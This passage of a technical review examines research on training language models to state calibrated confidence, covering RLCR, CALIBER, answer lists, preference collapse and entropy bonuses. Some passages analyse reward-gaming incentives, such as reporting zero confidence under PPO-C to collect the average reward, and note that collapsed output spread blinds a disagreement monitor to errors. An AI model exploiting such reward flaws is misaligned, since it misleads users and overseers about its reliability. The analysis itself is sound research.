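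The reported calibration errors also need careful interpretation. On MATH-500, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model has a Brier score of 0.020, but even on the 80% of questions where it is most confident, it gets more than a third wrong. The score is far too low to be a comparison with correctness. It appears to compare the stated uncertainty with the disagreement target, so it shows that the model learned to report that target.

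Accuracy on the more confident half of the questions is better evidence. On TriviaQA it was 65%, compared with 57% for the best of the other methods tested. On MMLU-Pro it was 57% against 46%, and on MATH-500 the two tied at 74%. The disagreement among samples therefore helped identify which answers to trust. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be stable but wrong, and nothing in their target would expose such errors.

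### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to estimate its chance of success before it starts on a problem and again when it has an answer. The first estimate is trained toward the success rate across the group of rollouts, and the second toward the correctness of that rollout's answer. If six of ten rollouts are right, the target for the first estimate is 0.6 in all ten. The target for the second is 1 in the six right rollouts and 0 in the other four. The model also gets the usual correctness reward.

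For a confidence stated before reasoning, the group's success rate and individual correctness have the same average, so the best report is the same under either target, but the success rate is less noisy. For a confidence stated after reasoning, the best report depends on the target. If the policy samples according to its belief, its average success rate is 0.46, so a group target would pull the confidence in both A and B toward 0.46, when the correct values are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B.

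Training both numbers from the start failed. The first number varied little within a group, so its reward did too, and the other rewards outweighed it. The estimates soon narrowed to a handful of values and stayed that way. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the first number alone for 400 of the 500 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 100 steps on a 30-billion-parameter model.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds a related problem in RLCR. Models start out stating a small set of confidence values, and rarely low ones. RLCR lowers the calibration error, but the values stay concentrated. This is the same problem as with missing answers, because if all the rollouts in a group state 0.9, the group contains no evidence that 0.5 would have scored better.

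The table compares methods that Finlay and colleagues used for training on the same mathematics problems. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. For *CALIBER*, the figures use the confidence stated after the answer.

| | Correctness only | RLCR | *CALIBER* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, mathematics: accuracy | 78.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| 7B, mathematics: ECE | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| 7B, mathematics: AUROC | 0.502 | 0.753 | 0.806 |
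| 7B, TriviaQA: ECE | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| 7B, GPQA: ECE | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| 30B, mathematics: accuracy | 83.3% | 82.6% | 81.7% |
| 30B, mathematics: ECE | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 30B, mathematics: AUROC | 0.528 | 0.807 | 0.797 |
| 30B, TriviaQA: ECE | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| 30B, GPQA: ECE | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |

The gain over RLCR on mathematics is large for the small model and negligible for the larger one. These figures are probably a little optimistic for every method, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which checkpoint to report. The results on unfamiliar questions are more convincing, though *CALIBER* still had an ECE of at least 0.296 on SimpleQA, where all the models were right only about 5% of the time.

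Finlay and colleagues tested the choice of targets by swapping them. On mathematics, the swap made almost no difference to the small model's ECE, but it raised the larger model's from 0.022 to 0.087. The swap worsened calibration in all six comparisons on other datasets. Since it changes both targets at once, it can't show which one mattered.

Reasoning changed the stated confidence surprisingly little. On unfamiliar datasets, the small model raised its estimated chance of success by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. The estimate it gave before reasoning already contained most of the information in its final estimate.

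*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state a confidence r in its reasoning as well as a confidence q in its answer. It subtracts 0.4(q − r)² from the RLCR reward if the answer is right and 0.15r² if it is wrong. The idea is that a model shouldn't state high confidence in an answer if it has low confidence in the steps that led to it.

These penalties make the reward slightly improper. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by reporting 57% for the answer and 46% for the reasoning. Lowering the reported confidence could be useful, because models trained on one kind of question tend to be overconfident on others, but it only corrects the average level and doesn't help the model identify which answers are wrong.

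The results partly fit this reading. For Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar datasets, ECE fell from 0.20 with RLCR to 0.16 with *RL-ARC*, but AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely above chance. When Lee and Lee randomly shuffled *RL-ARC*'s confidences among the questions, ECE rose only to 0.19, still no worse than RLCR's. The Qwen3-8B results support the method better, since AUROC on those datasets rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

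*RL-ARC* also recovered some of the accuracy that RLCR had lost. On mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 59.5% of the time after correctness-only training, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after *RL-ARC*. The seven-point loss under RLCR is unusually large, since Damani and colleagues' models lost less than one point on the kinds of questions they had trained on. One cause might be RLCR's weak incentive on questions that the model expects to get wrong, but nobody has tested that.

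### Several answers in one response

A single stated confidence can show that A has a 60% chance of being right, but not how the other 40% is split among other answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several different answers at the end of one chain of reasoning. The basic reward is the number of listed answers that are right. If only one answer can be right, the expected reward is the total belief in the listed answers. In the running example, the best list of two answers is A and B, with an expected reward of 0.9.

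A second version has the model state a confidence for each answer and subtracts the average squared error of those confidences from the reward. An answer with belief b then contributes b − b(1 − b)/K to the expected reward, where K is the length of the list. With K = 3, A contributes 0.52, B 0.23 and C 0.07, so every plausible answer earns more than nonsense.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers per question on each of three datasets. DDXPlus describes patients and accepts several plausible diagnoses. HotpotQA questions have one right answer, but the researchers removed paragraphs needed to find it, so the model often can't determine it. MBPP asks for short Python programs, and different programs can be correct. The researchers compared each list with three separate samples from a model trained to give a single answer. In each table cell, the first number is for the separate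 samples and the second is for the list, both without confidences.

| | DDXPlus | HotpotQA | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of right answers per set | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.17 → 0.27 | 0.98 → 1.35 |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.29 → 0.49 |
| Tokens for three answers | 1,191 → 677 | 1,466 → 544 | 512 → 235 |

The lists covered more right answers on every dataset. They also used roughly half the tokens or fewer, because the model reasoned once instead of three times. But the first diagnosis on the list was right less often than a single-answer model's diagnosis. With confidences added, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.43, probably because the reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so training gives the model no incentive to put its best answer first. The trade-off may be worthwhile for a doctor who reads the whole list, but it isn't for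 software that acts on the first entry.

The coding gain is less impressive than it looks. When asked for a list, the untrained model already got its first program right 34% of the time, more often than the single-answer model did after training. The measure of variety for programs can also overstate variety, because it counts any difference in code structure. In one example, the third program on the list does the same thing as the first and differs only in which intermediate values it assigns to variables.

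Adding the confidence term improved calibration on diagnosis. For the chance that a list contained a right answer, ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.02. For the first answer alone, it was 0.01, about as good as single-answer RLCR at 0.02. The method largely failed on HotpotQA, where the first answer's ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, even though the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. Exploration during training could in principle have corrected this, but Puri and colleagues found that it didn't. An explicit "none of the above" entry might help, since the model could assign it the probability that every listed answer is wrong.

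### What happens to the output spread

None of these rewards depends on how often the policy gives an answer. With honest confidences, an A rollout earns an average of 0.36 under RLCR and a B rollout earns 0.09. The gap of 0.27 is almost as large as the 0.30 gap under a plain correctness reward, so the best policy still answers A every time. In general, the gap between two answers with beliefs b₁ and b₂ is

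b₁² − b₂² = (b₁ − b₂)(b₁ + b₂).

The first factor is the gap under the correctness reward, and the second is at most 1 when only one answer can be right. RLCR therefore still pushes the model toward the likelier answer, but more weakly than the correctness reward does, especially when both answers are unlikely.

Suppose a policy reaches that optimum on the hundred questions it can't tell apart. It always answers A and states 60%, which is perfectly calibrated. Its samples all agree, so a monitor that flags answers when samples disagree would flag none of the forty wrong ones. The same monitor might have worked well on the model before training, and an improvement in the stated confidence wouldn't show that the monitor had stopped working.

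How far real models move in this direction is unclear. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning steadily lowers the entropy and variety of outputs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of calibration rewards. Puri and colleagues offer a more direct comparison. They counted distinct answers among three samples from single-answer models. On DDXPlus, 50% of the answers were distinct after RLCR and 62% after correctness-only training (33% would mean all three samples agreed). On HotpotQA, RLCR had the higher share, 62% against 59%, and on MBPP the two were nearly equal. RLCR therefore doesn't reliably preserve more spread than correctness-only training. The counts also don't show whether the remaining disagreement still predicts errors. Testing that would require measuring semantic entropy or agreement rates on the same questions before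 and after RLCR, and comparing how well they rank right and wrong answers.

List training moves variety from across responses to within each response. A policy could write the same list of A, B and C every time, with confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its responses would have no spread. The trained models' lists still varied from sample to sample. On DDXPlus, ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses, compared with about four in thirty separate samples from the single-answer model.

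Methods that reward only the stated confidence don't directly train the answers. Yu and colleagues say that this kind of training, with sample agreement as the target, leaves the answer distribution largely unchanged. This preserves a useful spread only if the model still has one when the training starts. For example, Shi and colleagues take their target from samples drawn before the uncertainty training. If correctness training had already made the model almost always answer A, their method would teach it to state almost no uncertainty about an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

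## Whether these objectives conflict with rewarding one confident answer

In the running example, probability matching lowers the accuracy of a single sample from 60% to 46%. In general, it costs

b₁ − Σ b²

in accuracy, where b₁ is the belief in the likeliest answer. Since Σ b² is at least b₁², the cost can't exceed b₁(1 − b₁), which is at most 25 percentage points. With only two candidate answers, the worst case is 12.5 points, when the beliefs are 0.75 and 0.25. The cost is zero if the model is certain, and also if it is evenly split, because every candidate is then an equally good guess. Matching is therefore expensive mainly on questions where the model has a clear favourite but also serious doubts.

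### Mixing the two rewards

A trainer might try to get some of both by giving each rollout the reward

α·c + (1 − α)(c − p),

where α is the weight on plain correctness. This simplifies to c − (1 − α)p, so the mixture only shrinks the penalty for common answers. Averaged over the hundred questions that the policy can't tell apart, the push on each answer is b − (1 − α)p. At the best policy, every answer still in use must get the same push, because otherwise moving probability toward the answer with the larger push would help. Calling that shared value μ gives

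p = (b − μ)/(1 − α),

with negative values replaced by zero and μ set so that the frequencies sum to 1. At α = 0.5, for example, μ is 0.2. A then gets 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8, B gets 0.2, and C gets nothing.

| Weight on correctness, α | Frequencies of A, B, C | Chance that one sample is right | Overconfidence of the top share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.63, 0.30, 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
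| 0.3 | 0.71, 0.29, 0 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 or more | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The policy abandons B once the push on A, even at a frequency of 1, is at least as large as the push on B at a frequency of 0. That happens when b₁ − (1 − α) ≥ b₂, or

α ≥ 1 − (b₁ − b₂).

The threshold here is 0.7, which is one minus the gap between the top two beliefs. It falls to 0.65 if the trainer estimates p from groups of eight and subtracts the group's mean, because the subtraction weakens the penalty further.

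A single α therefore affects questions very differently. At α = 0.5, all samples agree whether the model's beliefs in two answers are 0.75 and 0.25 or 0.99 and 0.01, so the spread no longer distinguishes a 25% chance of error from a 1% chance. When the beliefs are 0.55 and 0.45, the samples still split, with frequencies of 0.60 and 0.40. Disagreement under the mixed objective is thus a rough sign that two answers are nearly tied, but the frequencies don't give the probability that an answer is correct.

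The scoring rule matters too. If the log score's reward, c/p, replaces c − p in the mixture, no α below 1 removes an answer completely, because the reward for a right answer grows without limit as that answer gets rarer. The answer frequencies are then 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07 at α = 0.5, and 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02 at α = 0.9. A KL penalty toward a calibrated reference similarly reduces the collapse but leaves some overconfidence.

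### Accuracy costs under correctness rewards

The same tension appears when researchers train other forms of confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions when the model is overconfident and is more confident in its right responses than its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes the right responses more common, which raises average confidence, while calibration requires it to fall.

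The proof covers only overconfident models. By the same algebra, the two gradients agree when a model is underconfident, as base models were when they reasoned through grade-school mathematics. The calibration gradient also treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target, so it leaves out how getting more answers right improves calibration.

In experiments by Ma and colleagues, GRPO with a correctness reward raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the AIME 2024 competition problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98. RLCR, which rewards a stated confidence alongside the answer, and CCGSPG, which adjusts GRPO using token probabilities, both reduced the overconfidence but were less accurate than GRPO. Ma and colleagues then rewarded the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this method matched GRPO's accuracy and beat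 RLCR's by 4.3% and CCGSPG's by 3.2%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model.

Output spread can't be given a separate reward from the answer, as stated confidence can. Stated confidence has its own tokens to reward, but the spread is the distribution of the answer itself, so any reward that changes one changes the other.

Other tests with correctness rewards mostly found some cost, though not always:

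- In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy under RLCR peaked at around step 400 and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving.
- *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* ordered a range of rewards from those that encourage overconfidence to those that encourage underconfidence. Accuracy held steady or fell along that range, possibly because the models declined to answer more often. Discrimination improved at first, then levelled off or got worse.
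- *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO gained more accuracy than supervised fine-tuning but stayed overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning was much better calibrated.
- *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports accuracy equal to or better than GRPO's on two Qwen2.5-Math models, without the usual loss of calibration.

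The last result is less of an exception than it seems, because the paper defines calibration as the correlation between confidence and correctness, which is closer to discrimination. A model can rank its answers better without lowering its average confidence, so this goal needn't conflict with accuracy in the way Ma and colleagues describe.

Yu and colleagues' agreement reward, the target distributions in *MaD-RL*, and training on lists of answers also lowered accuracy in at least some tests.

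### What preference rewards add

Raters don't see how often the policy would have given each response, so a preference reward can't penalise spread directly. It affects spread only when one answer gets a higher reward than another, though without a KL penalty, any difference in reward is enough to affect it.

The reward may also depend on how sure a response sounds. Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2025) tested this on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They added a line stating a random confidence score from 0 to 10 and checked which version a reward model scored higher.

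ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, preferred the better response in 92% of the original pairs, but in only 41% when the better response carried a low confidence score and the worse one a high score. When the researchers compared two copies of the same *worse* response, ArmoRM preferred the copy with high confidence 87% of the time. A model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, had a weaker bias and chose the more confident copy 59% of the time. Part of this bias may come from unfamiliar text, since ordinary preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, but reinforcement learning can still exploit it.

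This bias concerns wording and doesn't by itself narrow the spread of answers. A policy could still give three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and write "I'm certain" next to each. The spread changes only if confident wording goes with some answers more than others.

Leng and colleagues propose two fixes to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm they use. One of them, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on better responses, and the reverse on worse ones. In the Llama reward model they fine-tuned this way, the preference for high confidence on worse responses fell from 94% to 38%. It also fell on better responses, from 97% to 64%, although the training was meant to encourage it there.

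PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the score. Let r be the reward for the response with its confidence line removed, Δ a running average of such rewards, and s the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The new reward is

r + 2(r − Δ)(s − 0.5).

The model gets a higher reward by stating high confidence when its response scores above average and low confidence when it scores below. But the formula is linear in the stated confidence s, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. The model does best by reporting 1 if it expects an above-average reward and 0 otherwise, whatever its actual chance of being right. At s = 0 the formula reduces to Δ, so a model that states zero confidence gets the average reward for any response, however bad. This resembles the incentive to write nonsense when a Brier score is the only reward.

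The table averages the results over six datasets for Llama3-8B, reasoning before it answers. All the confidences are stated ones.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 0.348 | 0.570 |
| PPO | 64.4% | 0.298 | 0.579 |
| PPO, with prompts that ask for confidence | 63.9% | 0.348 | 0.538 |
| PPO-M | 66.1% | 0.256 | 0.573 |
| PPO-C | 65.8% | 0.208 | 0.575 |

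On these averages, ordinary PPO lowered ECE because accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues say that it worsens calibration. Calibration worsened when training also asked the model to state its confidence and used the biased reward model to score the result. Both repairs lowered ECE without reducing accuracy, so preference training and better calibration are compatible. But neither repair improved discrimination much, and it stayed well below 0.6. The repairs mainly lowered the model's stated confidence overall, without making it a better guide to which answers were wrong.

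### Matching the raters instead of pleasing them

Another line of work changes how preference training affects the output spread. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a case where 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer another. A policy that maximises the reward gives the first response every time, which they call *preference collapse*. They want the policy to give the two responses in the same proportions as the raters' preferences.

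Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that raters prefer one response to another are e^(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Matching the raters then means making each response's frequency p proportional to e^r. To find what achieves this, add a term R(p) to each response's reward. At the best policy, the derivative

r + R(p) + p·R′(p)

must be the same for every response. Matching requires r = ln p plus a constant, so R(p) + p·R′(p) must equal −ln p plus a constant. The left side is the derivative of p·R(p), and integrating gives

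R(p) = −ln p + constant + C/p.

The last term adds the same total for every policy, so it has no effect. That leaves −ln p, whose average is the policy's entropy. Matching the raters therefore requires maximising reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy.

The usual KL penalty does contain an entropy term, but ties its weight to the pull toward the reference policy. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, separate the two. With a weight η on entropy and β on the pull toward the reference, the best policy is proportional to

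ref^(β/η) × exp(r/η).

Ordinary training sets η = β, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer one of two responses and the reference policy gives both equally often, then η = 0.1 raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, and the model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. At η = 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1 unless the reference policy favors one response.

Full matching has proved hard to use. When Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to OPT-1.3B, a small model, the model produced unreadable text. An entropy bonus shifts probability toward meaningless strings because they vastly outnumber sensible ones. Restricting the bonus to natural-looking text solved this and brought the policy 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training did. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with an entropy weight between the usual value and 1. They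 suggest that large weights also reproduce rater noise. In one dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably random.

### Would matched preferences also match the chance of error?

Under favourable conditions, training on human preferences can make a policy's output spread match its uncertainty. Suppose a model can't distinguish between a hundred questions, and the right answer is A for sixty of them, B for thirty and C for ten. Raters look up the right answer before comparing two responses, and the trainer discards comparisons between two wrong answers. The odds are then 60 to 30 for A over B, 60 to 10 for A over C, and 30 to 10 for B over C. A reward model that also can't distinguish between the questions will fit rewards with e^r proportional to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A policy that matches those preferences gives each answer with the probability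 it assigns to that answer being correct.

Small changes break the match:

- **Ties.** If raters toss a coin when both answers are wrong, the fitted frequencies become 0.54, 0.28 and 0.18, which are too flat.
- **Mistakes.** If raters choose the wrong response in 20% of comparisons, the policy gives a wrong answer 20% of the time on a question with two candidates, even when it knows which is right.
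- **A better-informed reward model.** Suppose the reward model can tell the questions apart but the policy can't, and a right answer earns 5 and a wrong one 0. The policy then responds to average rewards of 3, 1.5 and 0.5, which give frequencies of 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. With larger rewards, it would be more overconfident still.
- **Wording.** The entropy bonus counts texts, not answer classes. If A has two natural wordings and B has ten, and each wording earns its answer's reward, B ends up 2.5 times as common as A.

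The most serious problem arises when raters can't check the answer. Their preferences then reflect what they find convincing, so a policy that matches them repeats popular misconceptions, as would one trained to match survey answers. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by requiring a match only for prompts with no single correct answer. Preference matching is therefore a reasonable way to preserve harmless variety or a range of opinions, but it can't generally replace a scoring rule based on correct answers.

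Slocum and colleagues found better calibration on factual questions. They trained a Mistral-7B model on preference data and measured the probabilities it gave to the answer letters in two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Standard DPO made the model's calibration worse than before training. A larger entropy weight brought calibration error below the starting model's, with accuracy similar to DPO's. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the raters' proportions carried information about mistakes, because almost anything that flattens an overconfident model's probabilities will lower its calibration error.

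In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one letter whether or not it is right. They fine-tuned preference-trained models on questions with known answers, with calibration as a goal, and cut expected calibration error (ECE) from between 14% and 20% to between 2% and 7%. They also describe a critical accuracy above which perfect calibration is impossible, but this is true by definition, because they set the threshold at the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model reaches. Rescaling a model's confidence usually leaves its top answer unchanged, so high accuracy needn't rule out calibration, at least for confidence in the top answer.

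Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use preferences, also contributes to the overconfidence. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) measured confidence after each stage of training that followed pretraining, and found that it rose every time, regardless of how accuracy changed. They explain this as a side effect of training a model to adopt a format, such as starting its answer with an option's letter, which makes it put more of its probability on one letter.

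### One answer or many samples

The objectives conflict for someone who asks once and acts on the answer. Under probability matching, they get the full loss of accuracy and no warning, because they never see the other samples. Slocum and colleagues' mathematics tests, also on preference-trained models, are consistent with this. Models trained with more entropy did worse when they had one attempt per problem. More entropy helped only on hard problems with many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, the more varied model found a right answer 10% more often than the DPO model.

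But a company could train the policy to match its belief and then show users the most common of several sampled answers instead of a single random one. In the running example, the most common of nine answers is right about 55% of the time, and the most common of fifty is right almost 60% of the time. The user gets nearly the accuracy of a policy that always answers A, and each answer's share of the samples gives a measure of confidence. For questions with listed options, the company can read the probabilities directly and show the top option, which removes the conflict without extra computation.

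This answers the objection in principle, but fifty samples take far more compute than one. Greedy decoding isn't a reliable shortcut, because a model that reasons first may follow a likely chain of reasoning to an answer that most other chains don't reach. The company will also remove the spread if it later trains the same policy on single-sample correctness or chooses between versions by their single-sample scores.

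Drawing extra samples also gives no more accuracy than a single sample from a collapsed policy, but disagreement among the samples warns the user that the model is uncertain. Whether this warning justifies the extra compute depends on whether the model could give it in words instead.

### Whether doubt belongs in the spread at all

This question came up after OpenAI published its GPT-4 technical report in 2023. A plot in the report showed that the pretrained model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated, and that later training made them less so. Many readers took this to mean that the model no longer represented how uncertain it was.

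After reward training, there is no reason to expect a language model's output probabilities to equal its beliefs. Suppose a person thinks the answer to a question is yes with 80% probability, and has to say either yes or no. Someone trying to be helpful says yes every time, so the chance of *saying* yes is 100%, though the belief in yes is still 80%. A pretrained model's probabilities can be read as a forecast of what comes next in a text, but after reward training they describe which response the model will choose. On this view, the plot shows a change in what the probabilities mean, and a model that needs to express doubt should write "probably yes".

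This argument is strong for any system that talks to people, and RLCR applies it by rewarding the most likely answer and an honest confidence estimate together. But the argument shows only that the belief could survive. Preference training gives the model little reason to report that belief accurately, and Leng and colleagues' results show that models trained this way can state confidences that barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidences can also be unstable. Yu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with RLCR gave noticeably different confidences in responses that contained the same answer.

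There is also a case for making a model's probability of giving an answer match its confidence that the answer is correct. If training on factual questions amounted to a proper scoring rule, it would directly push the answer probabilities toward calibration, and nobody would have to trust a separate report of confidence. A monitor could use these probabilities even when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence level. This matters more to people who study or supervise a model than to its users, who are better served by "probably yes".

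### Whether users are owed the same answer

Some researchers regard variation between answers as a defect in its own right. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) point out that new employees should hear the same company policy, and customers should get the same account of a warranty however they phrase the question. A bank that discloses different terms to different people may break the law. They accept that tutoring and health advice should vary with the person's circumstances, but not with irrelevant details of the prompt.

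One study trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with GRPO on pairs of questions about jobs and investments that differed only in the asker's gender. The reward has two parts. The first uses entropy to measure how varied the symbols within a response are, as a proxy for how informative the response is. The second is higher when the two versions of a question get responses with similar entropy. The reward uses neither correctness nor human preferences.

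The experiment provides little evidence about whether the model gives consistent advice. Two responses can recommend completely different careers and have the same symbol entropy, so the reward doesn't compare what they recommend. Before training, average entropy on job questions was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women, a small difference that wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). After training, both averages were 4.56. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may not capture the consistency users care about.

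Their moral argument doesn't depend on this experiment, and in their best examples it doesn't conflict with probability matching. A model that knows the terms of a warranty should be nearly certain of one answer, and a policy that matches that belief gives the same answer every time. Consistency and probability matching conflict only when the model is unsure. Two customers might then hear different terms by chance, which is unfair to whoever hears the wrong ones. But if the company trains the model to be consistent without making it more knowledgeable, every customer may hear the same wrong terms, and comparing samples will no longer reveal the mistake. A model that doesn't know the terms would do better to consistently say so and refer the customer to the written policy.
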